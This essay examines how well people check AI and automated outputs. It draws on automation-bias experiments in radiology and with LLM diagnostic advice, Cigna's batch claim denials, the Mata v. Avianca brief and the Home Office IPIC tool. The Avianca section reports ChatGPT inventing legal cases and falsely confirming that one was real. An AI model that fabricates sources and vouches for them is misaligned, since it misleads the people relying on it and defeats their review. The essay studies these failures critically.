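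Reversals also don't show who made the original mistake. The first decision may have come from a classifier, a moderator, or a moderator who confirmed a classifier's flag, so a total that combines them doesn't measure how well people check machines. Posts that a moderator wrongly left up are less likely to be counted as reversals, because someone has to report the post and then contest the decision to leave it up.

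A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the first decisions were good or that the people handling appeals were rubber-stamping them. Outside review helps a little. Users can take a dispute to an independent settlement body. The Commission reported that in the first half of 2025 these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Very few users go that far, and those who do are unusually determined, so the figure can't be applied to ordinary posts. It does show that an outsider would often reject a platform's final decision.

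### Whether reviewers keep the skill to check

A reviewer can catch an AI's mistakes only while still able to do the work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues looked for a loss of skill among doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the software arrived, they used it for some examinations and not for others.

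The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the software caused the drop, the doctors had become worse at searching unaided within three months.

It may not have been the only cause. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also lower than the 28.4% before they had it. Since such software generally helps doctors find more, something else had probably changed, perhaps the patients or the workload. The study was observational and can't separate these possible causes.

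The result is still a warning for anyone who relies on human review as a backup. Activity theory would predict it, because people stop practicing the part of a skilled routine that a tool takes over, but so would any theory in which skills fade without use. The study measured doctors' unaided searching, not whether they noticed when the software was wrong.

### What the records leave out

An unedited note doesn't show how carefully a doctor read it, or whether they read it at all. Logs of screen time may help show this, and *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* used such data from a network of emergency departments. Among 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without AI, the median time spent actively editing was 19.2 minutes with it and 18.4 without, a difference that was not significant. Those clinicians evidently did not just click "accept".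 But the total doesn't separate checking what the AI wrote from adding what it left out, and a clinician could spend 19 minutes on the plan without reading the history.

Records show even less about why reviewers change a draft or leave it alone. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, argue that plausible drafts, time pressure and an employer's expectation of speed can each make reviewers check less carefully. All three would result in a note with few changes, so the record would not show which remedy is needed.

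Some software prompts reviewers for their reasons, but the answers are hard to interpret. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure treatment and had to pick a reason from a list. The most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement. A hospital could check the chart for a second reading, but if there wasn't one, the clinician might have forgotten, run out of time, or picked the first reason that would close the window.

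## Experiments on people checking AI outputs

An experimenter who plants a wrong dose in a draft knows where it is and can count how many reviewers catch it. Hospital and court records rarely allow this. An experimenter can also assign people at random to different conditions, so a large difference in results probably comes from the conditions rather than the people. But the experiments use invented patients and short sessions, and errors turn up far more often than in software a hospital would keep using.

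### Planted errors in replies to patients

In an experiment close to everyday review, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to edit the replies before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors, listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) mistaken for a stomach bug.

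PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of 20 physicians missed each of the four errors in the AI-generated drafts. Only five flagged the problem with the child's reply. On average, physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and one physician caught all four. Afterwards, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

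Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of review would have counted those physicians as careful.

The researchers suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most drafts were fine. That is possible, but more than one in five drafts had an error, and the session was only 18 messages long. Some physicians may not have known the current vaccine advice or recognized ketoacidosis from a parent's message. Every physician worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have made the same mistakes writing their own replies.

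Biro's experiment also can't show how many errors would reach real patients, because its physicians had to start from an AI draft, whereas staff at the New York health system usually didn't use the draft they were given.

### Wrong suggestions to radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

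| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

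These differences are too large to be due to chance, but they overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues compared readings made with right suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, rather than to readings made without any suggestion. If a radiologist working alone would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly, part of the gap comes from right suggestions improving accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also notes that the experiment involved no real AI, so the figures can't be applied directly to practice.

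*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both with and without it. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% without AI to 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the experiment may have missed an effect on the very experienced readers.

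### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In a much larger experiment, radiologists relied on the AI too little. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 professional radiologists read chest x-rays of past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, a radiologist saw the x-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimated probability of disease, or both. The researchers judged the answers against the pooled opinion of five specialists.

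The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. It improved when the AI's estimate strongly indicated that a disease was absent, and worsened when the estimate was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

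To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. In simplified form, leaving out a constant:

log-odds with AI = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.87 × log-odds without AI

Someone who combined the two correctly would give each a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI supplies independent evidence that should multiply the odds by 16. The odds should then be 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at about 38%.

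With that mistake alone, the AI would still have helped, just less than it should have. But the radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both were based on the same x-ray, so they counted some of the same evidence twice. When the AI put the chance of disease between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, although someone who allowed for the overlap would have lowered them.

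Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to combine the AI's output with their own judgment, a hospital should usually give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. That follows if only accuracy and cost matter, but this arrangement wouldn't satisfy a law that requires a person to be able to override the AI on each case.

Dratsch's results and Agarwal's are compatible, because a radiologist can give an AI too little weight overall and still be misled when it is wrong. The advice also differed. Dratsch's readers got a single suggested rating after ten correct ones, while Agarwal's got probabilities and had already seen 50 examples of the AI's output. The underuse in Agarwal's chest x-ray experiment resembles what Lebovitz and colleagues saw in the breast imaging department at Urbanside. But the experiment took place outside a hospital department,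 so a hospital's routines can't be the only reason that radiologists discount AI.

### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give reasons for a wrong answer, which may make the answer more persuasive than a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

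Physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained flawed advice. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Training clearly did not make these physicians immune to the errors, but it may still have helped, as the study had no untrained group to compare them with.

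Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease. Each physician answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

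The citations made a large difference when the AI was wrong and the physician had been right:

| Physician's view of the AI's sources | Kept the right answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None supported the AI | 23 of 25 | 92.0% |
| At least one supported the AI | 8 of 23 | 34.8% |

The physicians had inspected the evidence before giving up a right answer, so they were not rubber-stamping. Telling them to check the sources would not have helped, because they had just done so. However, Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. A physician already persuaded by an answer may have been more willing to see support for it.

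Professional experience offers some protection against AI errors outside medicine too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and people recruited online made decisions about teaching. When the AI supplied a wrong label without an explanation, tutors gave wrong answers 66.0% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions made fewer mistakes on the same questions.

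In law, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a better result. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant has not responded, but someone still has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. The researchers defined over-reliance as following a wrong AI recommendation on an item that people without the AI got right. Reviewers followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from correct advice than they lost from wrong advice. Mistakes may have been easier to find because reviewers worked through a list of separate requirements rather than a free-form reply to a patient.

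Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to different combinations of AI access and training, and found that training tailored to the AI assistant made judges more likely to adopt it. Higher adoption does not show that judges were better at catching the assistant's mistakes.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) covers a task similar to content moderation. The 450 participants reported illegal posts in a simulated feed with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. But they acted as users filing reports, without the queue, quota and audits that shape a paid moderator's decisions.

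### Rare errors and short deadlines

People are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. A reviewer looking for an occasional error in mostly sound AI drafts has a similar task, though the experiment did not involve AI.

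Most experiments on AI review avoid this problem by making errors common. The share of wrong outputs was 22% in Biro's experiment, 30% in the main part of Dratsch's and 50% in the Pakistani trial's treatment group. The rate of potentially serious errors in the Davis notes was 5.3%. Planting so many errors is practical, because observing 100 of them would take about 1,900 drafts at the Davis rate, compared with 450 at Biro's. Cancer studies also make disease more common than it is in practice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used one mammogram with cancer for every healthy one, a far higher share than in a screening clinic.

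If people miss more errors in drafts when errors are rare, as they do with rare targets in pictures, reviewers in a clinic with accurate software will catch a smaller share of its errors than reviewers in a laboratory do. The effect with pictures appears without a manager or a quota, which favors the attention account.

The effect of time pressure is less settled. In an online experiment published in 2022, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found that people were less likely to follow an AI's wrong prediction when they had more seconds to think. This result is consistent with every explanation of poor review.

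Agarwal's radiologists, however, had no explicit time limit and still combined the evidence badly. They spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient, and seeing the AI's estimates made them about 4% slower. Most worked for companies that paid them by the patient, so taking longer cost them money. But 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital system received no payment, and their speed and accuracy were similar. They took 166 seconds per patient, compared with 173 and 155 in the two paid groups. The groups differed in other ways, but the comparison gives little reason to think that piecework pay was the main problem. Someone who misunderstands how the AI's estimate relates to their own can make the same mistake even with more time.

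### Accountability and rewards

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. They told some participants in a computer-based flight task that they would be accountable for their performance. Those accountable for overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with the automated aid than other participants. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not help in the same way. This suggests that employers who grade reviewers on speed shouldn't expect that accountability to improve their checking.

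In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) studied 96 licensed physicians working with a language model. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw the AI's diagnosis, and could revise their own if the two differed. The researchers split the physicians into four groups of 24 and gave each group a different statement about who was responsible.

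| Rule | Final accuracy | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to +9.8) |
| Responsibility shared equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to +0.7) |
| Reminder of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% | +12.5 points (+4.3 to +20.7) |

Telling physicians they were fully responsible changed almost nothing. Physicians already expect to answer for their diagnoses, so they may not have learned anything new from the statement, and nobody faced a real penalty. With 24 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

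The 12.5-point gain is harder for activity theory to explain, because the theory implies that reminders alone have little lasting effect. But ten cases can't show whether a gain lasts, and Liu and Wu acknowledge that people may tire of the prompts. The experiment also measured how often physicians made correct diagnoses, not how often they caught AI errors. Physicians in this group changed their answers more often than those in the control group. If the AI was usually right, they could have improved just by agreeing with it more.

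Agarwal's team randomly offered some radiologists a $120 bonus that depended on accuracy, and found no significant difference in how the AI affected their performance. This is only limited evidence against the incentive account, under which people should respond promptly when rewards change, because the bonus was a weak incentive. The researchers set the odds so that about 30% of people in a pilot would have won. In the largest part of the experiment, a radiologist read 60 patients' cases, which takes nearly three hours, and raising the chance of winning from 30% to 40% was worth $12 on average. A hospital that disciplines doctors for missed errors gives them a much stronger incentive, and this experiment didn't test how doctors respond to that kind of pressure.

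### Effort and the order of judgment

Checking an output can take more effort than accepting it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, which fits the incentive account.

Experiments on how to present AI advice also provide evidence about effort. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated whether statements were factually correct, on items where the AI was not very confident. When they saw the AI's verdict with its evidence or confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only the search results, they were no longer misled, but they did no better than people with no help. The researchers think these raters may have ignored the search results.

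This resembles the predicted switch between rubber-stamping and disregard, but the experiment doesn't establish that effort was the cause, because a verdict is also more persuasive than a list of links. It still suggests that hiding the AI's answer can replace rubber-stamping with disregard. Showing raters two contrasting verdicts also reduced over-reliance, but the raters then gained nothing from the AI when it was right.

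*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested another compromise, in which people saw the AI's two most likely answers and had to choose between them. This raised accuracy by 17.4 points on questions where the AI's own answer was right. Where the AI was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance.

Employers can also decide whether reviewers must commit to an answer before they see the AI's, as the radiologists at Urbanside had to. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether the order matters, using 70 US physicians and a language model set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who saw it second scored 82%, and those who used only conventional resources scored 75%. The 3-point difference was not significant, and the trial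 was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size.

On final diagnoses and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher. This doesn't show that the order is safer, because the researchers planted no errors, and when an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more closely tends to raise their scores.

Going second also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, but 3% of the time when the AI went first. When the AI went second, it was given the physician's answers and apparently repeated them. To get an independent second opinion, a hospital would have to withhold those answers until the AI had produced its own.

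Chanda's physicians also answered first, and they still abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI disagreed and was wrong. Answering first may help, but it doesn't always prevent this error.

### Individual attention or working conditions

Biro's physicians missed errors with no patients waiting, and Dratsch's radiologists followed wrong suggestions with no manager counting their cases. Some of the failure therefore comes from how individuals handle advice, and it would be wrong to use activity theory to attribute all of it to the workplace. Inattention is only part of that individual failure. The physicians who read an AI's sources and were persuaded by them were paying attention, and the radiologists who took slightly longer when they had the AI's estimates seem to have been too, so breaks and shorter shifts would do little to help either group.

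Similar people did better or worse at checking AI outputs depending on what the experimenter held them accountable for, when a reminder appeared and whether they saw a finished verdict. An employer controls all three. The experiments support the general claim that working arrangements matter, but they don't favor activity theory over simpler accounts of attention and effort. None of them tested whether reviewers catch more errors when they learn that someone uses their corrections.

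People also bring their working habits into the laboratory. A physician who has signed hundreds of sound drafts may skim the first one in an experiment because checking has already become an operation. Part of what looks like a general human weakness could therefore have been learned at work. About 60% of the radiologists in Agarwal's study had used AI tools before. But when Yu and colleagues later analyzed the same data, they could not predict from radiologists' characteristics whom the AI would help, so habit is unlikely to be a simple explanation.

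Participants in an experiment may be careless because no patient suffers if they miss an error, or careful because they know researchers will score every answer. Agarwal and colleagues checked this by comparing their participants with the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and found no discernible difference in accuracy. Nobody has made that comparison for the physicians in Biro's study, who might read a message more closely if they knew the child.

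## Investigations after review has failed

Journalists, courts and regulators can sometimes obtain documents that an organization would be unlikely to show a researcher, such as a spreadsheet of how many cases each reviewer cleared, or the training guide for an internal tool. They can use these to work out who had to check what, how long reviewers had, and what disadvantages reviewers faced if they objected.

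Documents from these investigations can't show how often review fails. Cases usually become known because somebody complained or sued, and a reviewer who quietly corrects a mistake leaves no file. If the lawyers at a firm catch 99 of 100 invented citations before filing, the public record will contain only the one they missed. A firm that checked nothing but had only one invented citation would leave the same record.

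### Insurance denials signed in batches

In many US states, a health insurer's doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, used software to compare claims with PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), a list of the tests and treatments it would pay for with each diagnosis. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors then rejected the mismatches in batches with an electronic signature, without seeing the patients' records. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

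The doctors count as reviewers here because they were answerable for a result that software had produced. That software, PxDx, matches codes against a list, which is much simpler than machine learning, and Cigna (2025) denies in a court filing that PxDx is an "algorithm" at all.

Cigna's internal records show that its doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The last column below is for comparison and is based on an assumed five minutes to open and read each file.

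| | Denials in two months | Hours at 1.2 seconds each | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor with the most denials named in the report | 121,000 | 40 | 10,083 |
| Second doctor | over 80,000 | 27 | 6,667 |
| Third doctor | over 63,000 | 21 | 5,250 |
| All Cigna doctors | over 300,000 | 100 | 25,000 |

A full-time doctor works about 340 hours in two months, so reading the files behind the first doctor's denials would have taken around 30 doctors. If all these figures cover the same two months, three people signed most of the denials.

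Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody is denied care because the reviews take place after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and declined to explain further. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that neither doctors nor nurses review PxDx cases.

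The doctors could approve a denial with one click, but to object they would have had to find and open a file that the process did not show them. Every month, Cigna also sent them a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. ProPublica doesn't report that Cigna punished slow doctors, so it is unclear how much the scorecard mattered.

The company's own incentive is easier to calculate. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. Its staff estimated that Cigna would then reject 17,800 claims a year it had been paying and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. On those figures, 100 denials would save $13,500, and Cigna would keep $11,325 even if all five appeals succeeded and each cost $300 to handle. A full medical review at the same $300 would have cost more than twice what each denial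 saved, which is why insurers used to pay many small claims without looking at them.

The 5% estimate may have been too high. US insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, according to PBS.

One patient who appealed, the physician Nick van Terheyden, had been denied coverage for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was how he would have found one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor's letter referred to van Terheyden's records, so access to them did not guarantee a sensible decision.

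Inattention explains very little of this, because even a fully attentive doctor could not have spotted a wrong denial on a screen that left out the patient's history. The case fits the incentive account if the incentive is the company's. It fits the view of oversight as display even better, because Cigna supplied a doctor's signature where state rules called for a doctor's judgment. A former official who helped conceive the system said that some executives thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

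In activity theory's terms, Cigna faced two demands that it could not meet together: a medical review of every denial, and a review cheap enough to be worth doing on a small bill. When demands clash in hospitals, nurses and therapists usually invent the workaround. Cigna's management designed the workaround itself and made it the official procedure, so telling the doctors to be more careful would not have solved the problem.

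### What courts and lawmakers did about PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let some of them proceed with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests). Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the ruling relied on Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. Drozd dismissed other claims, including every plaintiff's claim for the unpaid benefits.

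In August 2026, more than three years after the story appeared, the case was still at the evidence stage and the court had not decided whether the reviews were lawful. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and the two sides had agreed to share depositions with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. In another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated 12 August, they agreed to dismiss one plaintiff, which left two.

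Lawmakers have looked at the wider practice. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, written for employers, mentions bills in several states and cites a US Senate committee report which found that AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in denials of care after hospital stays. California has gone further with a law that, since January 2025, has allowed only a qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary and has required that person to consider the patient's own clinical history. The clinical history requirement matters more, since a doctor signed every PxDx denial.

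### A brief full of invented cases

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, among other things, that existing law or a reasonable argument for changing it supports the filing. A judge can punish a lawyer who signs without a proper basis.

*Mata v. Avianca* is still the best-known case of a lawyer relying on citations that an AI had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed the events in a June 2023 opinion. Steven Schwartz, an experienced New York lawyer, filed the suit in state court for a passenger who was suing the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart. When the case moved to a federal court where Schwartz was not admitted to practice, his colleague Peter LoDuca became the lawyer of record, but Schwartz kept doing the work.

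Early in 2023, Schwartz had to answer Avianca's request to dismiss the case. The firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal decisions, so he asked ChatGPT for cases, and it invented several. He asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered yes. LoDuca then signed the document. He had read it for style and flow but had not looked up any of the cases.

Looking up the cases would have been quick, and the two lawyers had weeks to do it. For LoDuca, signing had no immediate consequences, while checking would have meant doubting the research of someone he had worked with for more than 25 years. Avianca's lawyers soon reported that they could not find the cases. Schwartz and LoDuca still did not withdraw the citations, and when Castel ordered copies of the cases, they filed text that ChatGPT had written. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because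 of their conduct after Avianca's warning, and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Limited attention partly explains the failure, because LoDuca read the document but looked for the wrong things. The division of labor explains why he was the one reading it. The court required a signature from a lawyer admitted to practice there, and the lawyer who did the research was not admitted. The firm met the requirement by having LoDuca sign, without giving him any real part in the case. To an activity theorist, his review was a formality even before the firm used ChatGPT. The firm could probably have continued this way for years, because a human colleague's mistakes are rarely as easy to expose as a case that doesn't exist.

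Larger firms have had similar trouble. Senator Grassley (2025), who chairs the US Senate Judiciary Committee, cites a Reuters report that a judge disqualified three Butler Snow lawyers from a case over AI citations. Hardly any researchers have watched lawyers check AI drafts on an ordinary day, so there is little field evidence to compare with these scandals.

The researcher Damien Charlotin's worldwide database of court decisions about material invented by AI had passed 400 entries by late October 2025. It has certainly grown since, and it includes only inventions that a court noticed. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which supports the federal courts, knew of incidents but did not track them nationally.

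Federal rule-makers have concentrated on machine-generated evidence. Their proposed Rule 707, which was open for public comment until February 2026, would cover such evidence when a party offers it without an expert witness, but would not apply to citations in a brief. As of October 2025, the civil procedure committee had no AI proposal pending, so Rule 11 and the threat of discipline remained the means of dealing with lawyers like Schwartz and LoDuca.

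### Two court orders that judges withdrew

Judges' own staff have made the same mistake. In October 2025, two federal trial judges wrote letters explaining how their chambers had issued orders with AI-related errors (Neals, 2025; Wingate, 2025).

| | Julien Neals, New Jersey | Henry Wingate, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Opinion in a securities lawsuit, 30 June 2025 | Temporary order pausing a state law, 20 July 2025 |
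| Who used AI | A law school intern | A law clerk |
| Tool and purpose | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, to draft from public material in the case file |
| Who objected | The defendants' lawyers, on 22 July | The defendants |
| Correction | Withdrawn on 23 July | Replaced on 23 July |
| New safeguards | A written ban on generative AI for research and drafting; stricter review | Review by a second clerk; printed copies of every cited case |

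The two orders misquoted state law, referred to people who had no part in the case and attributed made-up quotations to defendants, among other errors, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Both judges say that every draft normally goes through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, and that someone had docketed an early draft by mistake. The citation software contains AI, so clerks have to check its results too.

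On this account, the reviewers never got the chance to read the drafts. Wingate blames "a lapse in human oversight" and Neals blames "human error", but neither explains how an unreviewed draft reached the public docket or who sent it there. The letters also share several sentences almost word for word, so they are not independent accounts, and each comes from the person who was ultimately responsible.

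Time pressure may have played a part in Mississippi. Wingate's emergency order was docketed on a Sunday, and he mentions "a very busy docket", but he doesn't say that haste caused the error. Nothing in Neals's letter points to a deadline. The New Jersey intern had also broken bans from both the judge and the law school. Neals had given his ban only orally and has now put it in writing, which removes one excuse but doesn't make hidden use of ChatGPT any easier to detect.

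Wingate's requirement to print cases is a better safeguard against invented citations, because nobody can print a nonexistent case from a legal database. Unlike a signature, the printout also proves that someone did the check. Printing cases would do less to catch a misquoted statute or a mention of someone who was never in the lawsuit, so the second clerk still has to compare the draft with the record.

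That second reading adds work to chambers that Wingate describes as busy, and he mentions no extra staff. Activity theory would predict pressure on the new check, especially when the next emergency order is due. Both judges also took unspecified action over the conduct of the junior person involved, which fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. But they also changed their procedures, so their response went beyond blame.

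The opposing side reported the problem in both cases, as Avianca's lawyers had in New York. A lawyer whose client will lose because of a bad citation has a strong reason to look it up, and the court has to respond. Cigna's patients had much less to gain from contesting a small bill, and most could not see how the company had made its decision.

### The Home Office's immigration tool

The UK Home Office uses a system called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for immigration enforcement. It applies fixed rules to information such as nationality, criminal record, health markers and barriers to removal. A caseworker then accepts or rejects each recommendation. The Home Office has refused to disclose exactly what IPIC recommends, but the campaign group Privacy International obtained redacted training guides through a freedom-of-information request. The guides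 refer to preparing people for removal from the UK, tracing people who have absconded and sharing cases with other government agencies.

According to Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), the guides confirm that caseworkers must choose a reason from a menu when they reject a recommendation but don't have to fill in anything when they accept one. For several uses of the tool, including removals, caseworkers have five days to change an acceptance but 20 days to change a rejection. They must look at information in IPIC and other databases, but the guides don't explain how to weigh it.

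Privacy International argues that this design pushes officials toward agreement, and in August 2025 it asked the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), to investigate. The Home Office had already given its side in an earlier dispute over the documents. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said that a person reviews every recommendation that would affect a migrant, that staff are free and encouraged to reject unsuitable ones, and that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". The Home Office added that accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system.

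The ICO accepted this explanation when deciding whether the Home Office could withhold information, but it did not test how careful caseworkers' reviews are. It also accepted that IPIC involves no profiling, but Privacy International points out that the Home Office, in its own data protection assessment, acknowledges profiling that could significantly affect people.

The Home Office's last point weakens the argument about effort. Choosing a reason from a menu takes seconds, and one of the options is "reason not listed". If the same caseworker has to set up the action after accepting a recommendation, accepting could take more work than rejecting. But a caseworker who rejects a recommendation must also update other records so that IPIC doesn't recommend the person again. Without timings, we can't tell which choice is quicker.

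The menu also has a sensible purpose, because the Home Office asks for reasons to find faults in its rules and data, and it can't learn much about a fault from a caseworker who agrees. But when it evaluated a pilot, it found that caseworkers chose "not listed" disproportionately often, which gives the maintainers almost no information. It also found that caseworkers accepted recommendations more often than under earlier systems. Privacy International treats this as a sign of rubber-stamping, but better recommendations would also raise the acceptance rate.

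The incentive account fits the design of IPIC only weakly, because the known difference in effort is small. Supervisors in Allegheny County also had to justify rejecting a score, but they had to do so in writing, and a team monitored their overrides. Demands may also conflict, because deciding whether to detain someone requires a detailed assessment of how soon removal could happen, the risk to the public and the person's vulnerabilities, while the Home Office has a backlog to clear. None of the disclosed material gives the time per case, so this is a guess. There is no direct evidence of inattention.

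Privacy International has a stronger case against a related Home Office tool for reviewing GPS tags on people on immigration bail. The tool could recommend keeping an ankle tag or switching to a handheld tracker, but not ending the tracking, and the form gave caseworkers nowhere to record that a person needed no tracking. If a caseworker proposed a switch, a manager could send the decision back to be redone, but a decision to keep the ankle tag could only receive feedback. During three months in 2023 when the Home Office used the tool in every such review, it ended tracking in about 16 of 1,768 reviews (0.9%). The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023, but Privacy International cites a letter from May 2024 that still mentions an automated recommendation.

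Courts have begun to examine what human reviewers do, as well as whether one is formally present. In a case that Privacy International cites, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber staff who reviewed fraud signals about drivers had not considered all the relevant information, and that Uber had not shown they were properly trained. It concluded that their involvement was little more than a "symbolic act". A British court need not follow that ruling, and IPIC's caseworkers may do better than Uber's staff.

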